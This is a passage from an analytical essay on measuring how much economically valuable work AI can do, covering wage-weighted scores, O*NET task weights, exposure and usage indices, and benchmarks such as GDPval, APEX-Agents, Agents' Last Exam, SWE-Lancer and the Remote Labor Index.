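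Suppose, in the three-occupation example, that all the clerks work for a government that bans AI from its offices. The machine could still do 80% of their work, so its wage-weighted score remains 60%. But the work it is allowed to take over is worth only $540 an hour from the developers and $60 from the aides, or a third of the economy's wages. If the definition depended on the work machines had taken over, the machine would become general when the government lifted the ban, even though the machine itself hadn't changed.

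This is a good objection to the profit target that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, but it is much weaker against a test suite, which testers can run before any employer has bought the system. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly for this reason. They call adoption rates and economic growth "lagging indicators", because electricity, aircraft and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy. Morris and colleagues themselves write that defining AGI by whether it *could* replace labour, rather than by how much it has replaced, would not require deployment. They also want test tasks to resemble things that people value in real life, which paid tasks generally do.

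Still, results from testing a system before anyone adopts it are less directly tied to its effects on society. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A test result may therefore overstate what a system will do for ordinary users, even where they are free to use it. Test results are relevant to the effects of AI, as the argument claims, but predicting those effects also requires knowing who will use the system and how well.

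### Measuring capability and forecasting impact

People use the definition both to measure what a system can do and to forecast how it will affect jobs and pay. A set of weights can suit one purpose but not the other, as a small change to the three-occupation example shows.

Suppose the population ages and the number of care aides rises from 40 to 160, while the machine and all wage rates stay the same. The aides then earn $2,400 of the $3,600 paid in wages each hour.

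| | 40 aides | 160 aides |
|---|---|---|
| Wage-weighted score | $1,080 / $1,800 = 60% | $1,260 / $3,600 = 35% |
| Average with equal weight per occupation | 60% | 60% |

The fall from 60% to 35% is correct and useful for a forecast. People now earn a larger part of their income from work that the machine does badly, so the machine would replace a smaller share of the economy's paid work even if every employer adopted it. But the fall is misleading as a measure of the machine's capability, which has not changed.

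If occupations are weighted equally instead, the average stays at 60% because the machine has not changed, but a finance minister who relied on it would not notice that two thirds of wages now went to care aides. The average also still depends on how finely the list divides the work. Testers could keep the wage-weighted score steady by fixing the weights at one year's wages and employment, but they would then have to explain why that year's payroll is a good guide to what a machine can do.

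Chollet's objection matters mainly for measuring capability. A forecaster can count skill that developers produced with training data, because a machine may displace clerks however it learned their work. But someone who wants to know whether a machine could handle an unfamiliar job needs to know how it learned the familiar ones. Adoption matters to the forecaster but should not affect a measure of capability.

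OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI is based on what the rival's system can do. It could apply while that system was still in a laboratory and had not affected anyone's wages, so whether OpenAI has to keep the promise should not depend on the number of care aides in the economy.

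## Turning occupations into a list of weighted tasks

The three-occupation example simply assumed that the machine could do 80% of the clerks' work. To estimate such a figure for a real occupation, researchers break the occupation into tasks, decide which tasks a machine can do and add up those tasks' weights. In a wage-weighted score, a task's weight is the product of two shares:

task's weight = occupation's share of all wages × task's share of the occupation's pay

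Wage statistics give the share only for whole occupations, so researchers need a rule for dividing each occupation's pay among its tasks.

### How O*NET describes a job

The tasks usually come from O*NET, which covers 923 occupations in detail. In the current release, the *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, or about 20 per occupation. Each entry describes one duty and belongs to exactly one occupation. A sample O*NET questionnaire includes the task "Meet regularly with parents to discuss children's activities and development".

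People who work in the occupation, or experts on it, fill in these questionnaires. For each task, they say whether it is relevant to the job. If it is, they rate its importance from 1 to 5 and choose one of seven frequencies, from once a year or less to hourly or more. A task's relevance score is the percentage of respondents who call it relevant. O*NET classes a task as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

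O*NET adds newly collected survey data once a year, according to a notice from the American Economic Association. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 release contained new task ratings for 205 occupations. At that pace, updating all 911 occupations that have ratings would take about four and a half years. Two years earlier, only 80 occupations received new task ratings, and at that pace a full round would take more than eleven years. The overall counts of updated occupations can be much higher because they include other changes. The December 2025 release updated all 923 occupations, but it changed such things as work styles, job titles and software, not task ratings.

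O*NET's *Task Ratings* file records the relevance, importance and frequency of each task, but not its pay or how long it takes. Every wage weight for a task therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be checked against O*NET data.

### Dividing $40 among three tasks

The inspectors added to the three-occupation example earn $40 an hour. Suppose that they work 40 hours a week and have three tasks.

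| Task | Importance | Frequency category | Times a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit sites | 5 | 5 (daily) | 5 | 24 |
| Write reports | 4 | 4 (more than weekly) | 2 | 12 |
| Answer queries | 2 | 7 (hourly or more) | 40 | 4 |

A machine can write the reports and answer the queries, but it cannot visit sites. Its score in this occupation is the share of the $40 assigned to the two tasks it can do.

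| Rule for dividing the pay | Visits | Reports | Queries | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $13.33 | $13.33 | $13.33 | 67% |
| Importance × frequency category | $18.18 | $11.64 | $10.18 | 55% |
| Importance × times a week | $8.85 | $2.83 | $28.32 | 78% |
| Hours spent | $24.00 | $12.00 | $4.00 | 40% |
| Cost of hiring an assistant | $32.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 | 20% |

Multiplying importance by frequency category gives 5 × 5 = 25 for visits, 4 × 4 = 16 for reports and 2 × 7 = 14 for queries, so visits get 25/55 of the pay. But the categories in O*NET's *Task Categories* are only labels for ranges. An hourly task comes up eight times in an eight-hour day, yet "hourly or more" is category 7 and "daily" is category 5. Using the actual number of times a week raises the pay for queries from about $10 to $28, which is absurd for a task that takes a tenth of the inspector's time.

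Dividing by hours avoids this, but someone would have to collect data on the hours. It also assumes that every hour of the job is worth $40. The employer may pay that much because few people can judge a site. It might be able to hire an assistant at $20 an hour for the desk work. The 16 hours of desk work would then account for $320 of the inspector's weekly $1,600, leaving $1,280, or 80%, for the visits.

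The choice of weights decides whether the machine passes in the economy where four occupations have equal wage bills and it scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the other three. If we weight tasks by importance and times a week, its overall score is 64%, so it passes. If we weight them by the cost of an assistant, its score is exactly 50%, so it fails, because it needs more than half.

Most real occupations have some twenty tasks, so the differences between rules may partly cancel out.

 

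In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) found that the choice of weights can matter very little. Gan scored 19,265 O*NET tasks for how far each consists of producing something rather than checking it, then averaged the scores by occupation, counting core tasks double. Among white-collar occupations, weighting the tasks equally, by importance or by frequency gave scores that correlated 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ones.

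This is good evidence that the ranking of occupations stays the same when the weights change. But none of Gan's alternatives used hours or pay, and a definition that requires "most" work depends on how high the scores are, which can change even if the ranking doesn't.

### Exposure scores

In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock published the method that most later exposure scores follow, in a paper called *GPTs are GPTs*. It works as follows:

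1. An annotator, either a person or GPT-4, reads a task description and judges whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality.
2. The task gets the label E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 if neither would be enough.
3. E1 counts as 1 and E0 as 0. E2 counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the researcher wants a strict, middle or broad measure.
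4. The researcher averages these values over the occupation's tasks, counting a supplemental task half as much as a core one.

For the inspectors, visits would be E0 and reports E1. Queries might be E2, because the model would need access to the inspectorate's records. Queries are supplemental because their importance is below 3.0, so the weights are 40% for visits, 40% for reports and 20% for queries. The inspectors' exposure is 40% on the strict measure, 50% on the middle one and 60% on the broad one.

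The paper's best-known result was that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed. A task can be exposed even if a machine can't do it alone. For example, writing a report counts as fully exposed if a model halves the time it takes, though a person still has to do the remaining work.

Gan's second set of scores is closer to what a definition of general AI needs. Gan used a language model to judge whether a frontier model with typical tools could perform each task, as described, to a professional standard. The average occupation scored 36%, and the average white-collar occupation scored 49%. Among white-collar occupations, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the 2023 exposure scores.

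Such a score has two dates, one for the task list and one for the AI being judged. Gan combined a task list from November 2021 with a judgment of AI as of 2026. Switching to the May 2026 task list hardly changed the ranking of occupations (correlation 0.998). However, Gan warns against using the 2026 scores to measure how exposed occupations were in 2022, before ChatGPT had spread, and uses the 2023 scores as an alternative.

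### What people ask chatbots to do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its Economic Index on use instead of judgments. A language model matched millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks by working down a tree of task groups, from broad to narrow. The first report, in 2025, estimated that about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks. Another Anthropic index, from March 2026, combines use with estimates of what AI could do.

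The original conversations are private, so outsiders cannot check them. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with various versions of ChatGPT. They kept about 1.67 million distinct English chats, and a language model judged 789,768 of them to be related to work. For each of these, one model summarised the request, a second found the three O*NET tasks with the most similar wording, and a third removed any that didn't really match. About 668,000 chats had at least one matching task.

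In the WildChat sample, only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, a tenth of Anthropic's figure. The samples differ in too many ways to infer much about work itself from this gap. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for their data, many of them used older models, and the researchers had fewer conversations, so they had to change how many were needed to count as use.

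Matching also creates errors. Somerstep and colleagues found surprisingly heavy use in protective services, the group that includes police officers and guards. This was because the group's tasks include translation. Each O*NET task belongs to one occupation, so a student's request to translate a paragraph can be counted as protective services work.

Even a perfect match would show only that somebody asked for help, not that the answer was any good. People may also not ask AI for help with tasks it does well, because their employer forbids it or they haven't thought of it. In Gan's data, Anthropic's usage scores correlated only 0.48 with judged capability among white-collar occupations.

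Somerstep and colleagues also tested capability directly, on almost 5,000 invented workplace scenarios covering 130 tasks in nine occupations. The model, Kimi-k2.5, made about 60% of the required calls to software tools correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow. It often had the right plan but got the details wrong. When a simulated user helped, it completed more of the workflow but made more errors in its tool calls. These results are weak evidence about real work, because Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools and the user.

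### The Iceberg Index

The Iceberg Index, published in 2025 by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), puts a wage value on skills instead of tasks. The team described each occupation as a bundle of skills and catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools by the skills they cover. It then used each occupation's wages to value the overlap between its skills and those the tools cover. Across the whole workforce, the overlap came to 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The part in computing and technology jobs, where AI use was already visible, came to only 2.2% of US wages. The rest was mostly in administrative, financial and professional work.

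The MIT team described the larger figure, 11.7%, as technical exposure and not a forecast of lost jobs, but news headlines reported it as the share of the workforce that AI could already replace. In the three-occupation example, the index can be about as high when AI can't replace anyone. If AI tools cover 15% of the developers' skills by value, 15% of the clerks' and 6% of the aides', the index is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.06) / 3, or 12%, but AI can't do any of the three jobs. The index would also be 12% if the tools covered 36% of the clerks' skills and nothing else.

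Having a skill is also easier for a machine than doing the work that uses it. A tool that can write can help with an inspector's report, but the report also requires knowing what was wrong with the building. Lists of skills also omit some abilities that machines lack. Prunty and colleagues point out that O*NET mainly lists skills that distinguish one adult worker from another. Nearly every applicant can find their way around a cluttered room, so there is little reason to list that ability, but a machine may not have it.

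### Old entries and missing work

A task list can become outdated as the work changes. Workers and experts can write in duties that the O*NET questionnaire omits. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts use these suggestions to decide whether to add a task. The August 2026 release included such emerging tasks for 49 occupations.

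O*NET also removes tasks from the list. Its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* explains that since release 29.0 a task has needed a relevance of 25% to stay on the list, up from 10%. O*NET now drops a task that a fifth of the workers do, whether the task is disappearing or only starting to spread. If a researcher weights tasks equally, each remaining task in that occupation then gets more weight, even though nobody's work has changed.

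Gan's near-perfect correlation between the 2021 and 2026 lists doesn't show that old entries do little harm. Most occupations go years between ratings, so it is quite possible that the work has changed a great deal and O*NET has not yet recorded it. The correlation would be near-perfect in that case too.

It is harder to correct for work that nobody writes down. An aide may notice that a patient is quieter than usual, and an inspector may know which builder's assurances to trust. If such work is not on the list, its weight is zero, and the rule for dividing pay assigns its share to the listed tasks. Suppose the inspectors spend a fifth of their time on unlisted work that the machine cannot do. The machine's score by hours would still be 40% on the listed tasks, but its true score would be 32%.

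The wording of the entries also causes problems. Michael Handel, a sociologist, writes in *The O*NET content model* that the database's questions and concepts are often vague or too complex, though he finds that its ratings generally correlate with wages in sensible ways. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) searched task statements for words such as "negotiate" and "counsel" to find work that depends on personal contact. They acknowledge that the search missed "Consult with clients after sales or contract signings to resolve problems" because it contains none of their keywords. HumRRO, a research organisation that works on O*NET, and one of the database's developers argue in a review that studies of AI and work should draw more on established research into how people perform their jobs.

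### Language models as judges

Scoring nearly 19,000 tasks by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model. Gan's results suggest that a model can score task statements about as well as people can. Four people independently scored 200 statements for how much each task involved producing rather than checking, and any two of them differed by almost 24 points out of 100 on average. For each person, the model's scores correlated more strongly with the average of the other three people's scores than that person's own scores did.

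But the four people did not check the capability scores, which are the ones that matter for a definition of general AI. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for a human check, because models that learned from similar text may well share the same mistakes. When two language models scored another sample of tasks for producing and checking, their answers correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.52 for the average pair of people.

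Prunty and colleagues use a language model to rate how demanding test questions are. They acknowledge that this could be circular, but reply that the model only applies criteria that human experts wrote. This defence is reasonable when the model rates what a task involves, but much weaker when it judges whether a system like itself could do the task, because the criteria don't specify what such a system can do.

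Human judges would also have to guess, and Prunty and colleagues note that such guesses go out of date as AI improves. The alternative is to give a system the work and have professionals grade the results. OpenAI does this in GDPval, with tasks from occupations it selected using O*NET.

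## Test suites sampled from occupational statistics

GDPval tests AI systems on work that OpenAI selected with the help of wage statistics. Patwardhan and colleagues narrowed the US economy down to 44 occupations in four steps:

1. They kept the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%).
2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it.
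3. They dropped every occupation whose tasks were less than 60% digital.
4. In each sector, they kept the five remaining occupations with the highest total pay.

Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44 instead of 45. The nine sectors produce about 76% of US GDP. Workers in the 44 occupations earn a much smaller share of US wages, a little under 30% if the wage total implied by the Iceberg Index is right.

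Assigning each occupation to a single sector has odd effects. General and operations managers work in every industry, but GDPval counts them as a retail occupation. Private detectives are also on the retail list, although they earn only $2.4 billion a year in total. In professional services, workers in the fifth occupation on the list earn $109 billion, and OpenAI left out whichever occupation came sixth, even if its total wages were many times those of private detectives.

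### Which occupations count as digital

OpenAI used its model GPT-4o to label every O*NET task statement for each occupation as digital or non-digital. OpenAI then weighted each task by the average of its frequency, importance and relevance ratings, after dividing each rating by the top of its scale (7, 5 and 100 respectively).

The inspectors from the previous section show how lenient this rule is. Suppose they all call their three tasks relevant. Site visits get a weight of (5/7 + 5/5 + 1) / 3, or 0.90. By the same calculation, reports get 0.79 and queries 0.80. The two desk tasks make up 64% of the total weight, so inspectors count as digital, even though they spend 24 of their 40 hours on site. Averaging three ratings gives most tasks similar weights, so a task that takes four hours a week counts almost as much as one that takes 24.

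Registered nurses, who have the second-highest total pay on the list, also passed the 60% test, although Dingel and Neiman found that hardly any healthcare practitioners could work from home. GDPval tests only nursing paperwork, such as writing a care plan, so a high score in nursing would be little evidence that a model could do the rest of the job.

### How professionals write and grade the tasks

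Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced in response. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a typical task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet, using a price list and following World Health Organization standards. The request contains all the instructions, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions.

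The published scores come from a public "gold subset" of 220 tasks, five per occupation. At launch, each model did every task three times, and three professionals from the occupation compared each result with the human's work without knowing which was which. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model at ordinary wages would cost roughly $100,000 or more. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

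Graders often disagreed. To measure by how much, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. The average was 71%. Two graders who chose winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work, and it agreed with human graders 66% of the time, though it did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models.

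Averaging over many comparisons removes much of the random disagreement between graders, but not the preferences they share. Presentation seems to have mattered a good deal. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch and was especially good at formatting and slide layout, whereas GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI gave it a long prompt that was mostly about checking its formatting. An employer might well pay for better formatting, but it would not make up for an error in a client's tax return.

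### From 47.6% to 74%

The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% when the benchmark launched in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking that December, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, the highest score Brand and Burnham found.

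A model that matches professionals has a win-or-tie rate above 50% when some comparisons are ties. If a fifth are ties, an equally good model wins 40%, loses 40% and has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. GPT-5.2 Pro's rate was higher, at 74%, with 60% wins, 14% ties and 26% losses.

The Charter's word "outperform" suggests that only wins should count. GPT-5.2 Pro would still pass, since it won most of its comparisons. A cheaper setting of the same model family won 50% and tied 21%, so it would narrowly fail unless ties also counted.

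Some of the rise may have come from preparing models for this kind of test. When OpenAI launched GDPval, it reported that training an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on the test had improved the model's score. Such training is a route to further progress, as the company said, but Chollet would object that a score obtained this way is weaker evidence of general ability. A few tasks have also become easier with time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

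### Wages choose the occupations but do not weight the scores

OpenAI used total pay to pick the occupations in GDPval, but pay does not affect an occupation's weight in the score. Every occupation has the same number of tasks and every task counts equally, so each occupation makes up 1/44 of the score.

| Occupation | Total pay, billions | Share of GDPval tasks | Share of the 44 occupations' pay |
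|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $477 | 2.3% | 16% |
| Registered nurses | $323 | 2.3% | 11% |
| Software developers | $239 | 2.3% | 8% |
| Order clerks | $3.9 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Concierges | $1.8 | 2.3% | 0.06% |

A model that matched concierges on all their tasks and general managers on none would get the same score as a model that did the reverse, although general managers as a group earn 265 times as much as concierges. The three occupations with the highest total pay account for over a third of the pay but only 7% of the tasks.

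One could turn GDPval into a wage-weighted score by averaging the results within each occupation and then weighting the 44 averages by total pay. But the gold subset has only five tasks for general and operations managers, so each would count for about 3.2% of the score, seven times as much as now. The score would depend heavily on whether those five tasks were typical of what managers do.

### What dollar weights would do

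Another way to bring pay into the score is to weight each task by its dollar value. OpenAI estimated this value by multiplying the hours a professional would need by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The full set of 1,320 tasks averages $391 per task, or about $517,000 in total. The most valuable task is worth $32,029, so it would make up 6.2% of the score under this weighting, compared with less than 0.1% under equal weights.

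Weighting tasks by dollar value mainly favors long tasks, because task lengths vary far more than wages do. The longest task in the full set takes 605 hours, which at $52.94 an hour comes to $32,029. The most valuable task is worth the same amount, so they are almost certainly the same task, and its value comes from its length rather than from high pay.

The rest of the distribution is also skewed. A quarter of the tasks are worth at most $71, half are worth at most $147 and three quarters are worth at most $354, so the most expensive quarter must hold at least 63% of the total value. If a model matches the professional on 60% of the cheaper tasks but only 30% of the most expensive quarter, it scores 52.5% with equal weights and at most 41% with dollar weights, which changes its result from a pass to a fail. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks at launch, so it is realistic to assume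 a lower score on the most expensive tasks.

Dollar weights would also make the score much less precise. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision is

effective number = n / (1 + c²)

where n is the number of tasks and c is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the mean. For the full set, c is $1,297 / $391, or about 3.3, so the 1,320 tasks would be worth only about 110. For the 220 public tasks, the effective number is about 67.

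A more basic problem is that the dollar value is the cost of doing a task once, regardless of how often employers need it. The cheapest task in the set is worth $8.53. An employer who needs it every working day spends about $2,100 a year on it, as much as commissioning the $32,029 project once every 15 years. An occupation's wage bill includes both kinds of work in the proportions in which they occur, but a sample of 30 requests does so only if the experts happened to choose them in those proportions. Weighting tasks equally also leaves out frequency, though it prevents one long project from dominating the result.

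### Costs with a reviewer included

When it launched GDPval, OpenAI said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than professionals. It added that these figures covered only the model's running time and fees, not the work of checking and using the output. The December claim that GPT-5.2 did the tasks for less than 1% of an expert's cost must also leave out checking, because checking alone is expensive.

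Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's fee, R is the cost of the review, w is the chance that the model's work is good enough and H is the cost of having the professional do the task. On the gold subset, H averaged $361 for 404 minutes of work. R averaged $86, because graders took 109 minutes to assess a task the first time they saw it.

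GPT-5's fee was about 76 cents, or 1/474 of $361. With w = 39%, the expected cost of trying it first is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, a saving of only 15%. Trying GPT-4o first, with w = 12.5%, would have raised the cost to about $402 per task.

At these prices, trying the model first saves money only if w is above 24%. Even a model whose work was always good enough would cut costs by a factor of only about four, since the review would still cost $86. At w = 74%, with the same fee, the expected cost is about $181, or half the professional's.

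The result also depends on the standard the model's work has to meet. The formula assumes that the professional starts over whenever the model's work is worse than a human expert's. But when OpenAI asked other experts to review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, about half of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and only 29% were bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only the work rated bad or catastrophic, the expected cost with GPT-5 would fall from $307 to about $151. This lower standard is close to the one Mertens and colleagues used.

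Trying GPT-5 first saves $54 per task on the original assumptions, but one $10,000 mistake that got past the reviewer in every 185 tasks would cancel that saving. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a mistaken diagnosis. However, the calculation leaves out the time a supervisor would spend checking a human's work, which makes the model look relatively worse than it should.

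### Later versions, and the missing Astra score

Human grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares pairs of AI answers, and each system gets an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. A system rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. In February 2026, the ratings put Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.2, but they can't show whether either is better than a person because GDPval-AA does not include the professionals' work. Gemini 3 Pro may also be a biased judge, and OpenAI's experience with its automated grader suggests that models judge work from their own model family differently.

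OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval, as Tech Trenches complained. The tables in the launch post contain 40 results, including some from tests of office automation, computer-aided design and reading string quartet scores, but none from GDPval. OpenAI's follow-up post for businesses, published a week later, doesn't mention it either. According to Tech Trenches, Astra's system card, the accompanying safety document, also omitted it.

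The more likely explanation is that earlier models had already done so well on GDPval that it was becoming less useful for telling new ones apart, though a bad score is also possible. In February, Brand and Burnham judged it the closest to saturation of the three tests they reviewed. OpenAI has since moved to a successor, GDPval v2, which its November 2026 *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described as an internal test of long, complex projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor.

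These gains are the latest official GDPval results, but they can't be compared with the 74% because the tasks are different. A gain of 6.2 points also doesn't show how close a model is to professional standard, since it could be a rise from 40% to 46.2% or from 90% to 96.2%. Outsiders can't check which occupations v2 covers or how OpenAI weights them, so v2 is weaker evidence about "most economically valuable work" than the original was.

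### APEX-Agents

Mercor, which sells expert work to AI developers, built *APEX-Agents* (2026) around three well-paid professions. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks. A model might have to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. Experts needed about two hours per task, compared with about seven for GDPval.

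The model works in a simulated office without web access and has to find what it needs among files and applications, many of which are irrelevant to the task. In about 90% of tasks, the result is a written answer, which another language model checks against a list of facts it should contain. These lists make grading much cheaper than in GDPval, but nobody compares the result with a professional's work. A pass therefore shows that the answer met the task writer's requirements, not that it was as good as what a lawyer or banker would have produced.

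The main score is Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model completes on a single attempt. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at launch in January 2026, with 24.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30% by February. A score of 30% could mean that the model reliably does 30% of the tasks, or that it has a 30% chance on each. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists two other measures that help distinguish these cases. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that the model completes at least once in eight attempts, and Pass^8 is the share that it completes all eight times. Both would be 30% for the reliable model, but if the model had a 30% chance on each task, Pass@8 would be about 94% and Pass^8 almost zero, so an employer would have to check everything it did.

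None of these scores estimates the share of bankers' or lawyers' work that a model can do. Mercor revised the tasks with the help of language models to make them harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made them unrepresentative of real work. They also suspect the scores understate what models can do. The test gives a model 79 tools, many of which only wrap ordinary programming tools that the model could probably use better directly.

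### Agents' Last Exam

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, used the official list of occupations but not the wage data. They grouped occupations that use software in similar ways and excluded sectors whose main work is not digital, which left 55 fields in 13 broader areas. They deliberately did not choose industries by their contribution to GDP. When they sorted the tasks of 16 earlier tests into the same 55 fields, 13 fields had no tasks.

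More than 250 experts helped build the test, which had 1,490 tasks at publication, 323 of them still awaiting final checks. Experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The team has published only about a tenth of the tasks, to stop developers from training models on the rest. One of Chollet's objections therefore applies less to this test than to GDPval, whose scored tasks are all public.

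A computer program scores most of the work by comparing the model's files with an expert's or by checking whether the model reached certain milestones. Sun and colleagues therefore accept only tasks whose results can be checked. For example, they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. This method avoids the disagreements between GDPval's graders, but it excludes work where the client wants something new and there is no right answer to compare it with.

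In the June 2026 paper, systems fully completed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex software running GPT-5.5, completed fewer than 10% of the hardest tasks and fewer than half of the easiest ones. Scores in later announcements look much higher. At its launch in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 55.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6%. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on GPT-6 Astra's score by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much, which would put it at about 64.5%.

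Much of the difference may come from the scoring. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* explains that the November comparison used partial credit, and the September figures probably did too. A model that reached six of ten milestones in every task would score 60% with partial credit, but 0% if only completed tasks counted. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 64.5% therefore doesn't mean it can complete 64.5% of the projects. The completion rate would be more useful to an employer who needs finished projects.

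OpenAI also reported a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113. The leaderboard excluded the nine on which a fallback model had been used. If Fable averaged 59% on its 113 tasks, its average over all 122 would be between about 55% and 62%, depending on its scores on the other nine. GPT-6.2 Astra would still lead by 2.5 to almost 10 points.

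## Test suites sampled from paid freelance projects

GDPval's dollar values are estimates based on typical wages. A test can instead use work that a client has already bought, so that each task comes with a price and a finished product that satisfied the buyer. Freelance projects also fill a gap in tests based on official wage statistics, because the US wage survey omits the self-employed.

### SWE-Lancer

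In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, worth $1 million in total. According to LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)*, a page on a site that collects AI test scores, the jobs range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. For most kinds of job, the model writes code, and automated tests check whether the whole program works. For managerial jobs, the model chooses between technical proposals and passes if it makes the same choice as the original manager.

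A model "earns" the price of each job it gets right, though nobody pays it. The $32,000 feature therefore counts as much as 640 of the $50 bug fixes. It makes up about 3% of the possible earnings but less than 0.1% of the jobs.

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) reports that the best models failed most of the jobs at launch. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer* lists scores of 32.6% for GPT-4o, 37.3% for GPT-4.5 and 66.3% for the later GPT-5.1 Codex. On the IC-Diamond subset, GPT-5.2 scored 74.6% and GPT-5.3 Codex 81.4%. The site also lists 100% for GPT-5 on the subset, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since two later OpenAI models scored lower. Models have gone from failing most of this work to passing most of it, at least on the subset, but all of the work is software.

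*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* proposes a similar test of more than 1,100 programming tasks that a computer can grade. Its prices are estimates, so it loses the main advantage of using freelance work, which is having real prices. The reported average price of about $306 and total of roughly $1.6 million are also inconsistent, since 1,100 tasks at $306 come to about $340,000.

### The Remote Labor Index

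The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, built a test with a much wider range of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost $143,991. The projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, architecture, 3D modelling, game development and data analysis. One client wanted five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models. Another wanted three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the rest of the apartment.

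The team collected most of the projects by advertising on Upwork and paying freelancers for samples of their past work, at an average of $41 each. It found others online or commissioned them. The professionals reported the project prices themselves, giving either what the freelancer earned or what they thought would be fair for doing the work again, so some prices are estimates too. About 5% of the projects have no price.

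The average project cost $633 and took 29 hours, or about $22 an hour. That is below the average US wage of $32.66, though prices on a worldwide platform depend partly on where the freelancers live. A few large projects pull up the average price. The median was $200, and the most expensive project cost $22,500.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files, and it may not ask questions. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. Three evaluators judge each result independently, and the majority decides. If the professional's work has a minor flaw, the evaluators must tolerate a similar flaw in the agent's.

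### Automation rate, dollars earned and autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues report three measures of how much of the work AI can take over:

- The automation rate is the share of projects that an agent completes at least as well as the paid professional did.
- Dollars earned is the total price of those projects, using what the professional charged.
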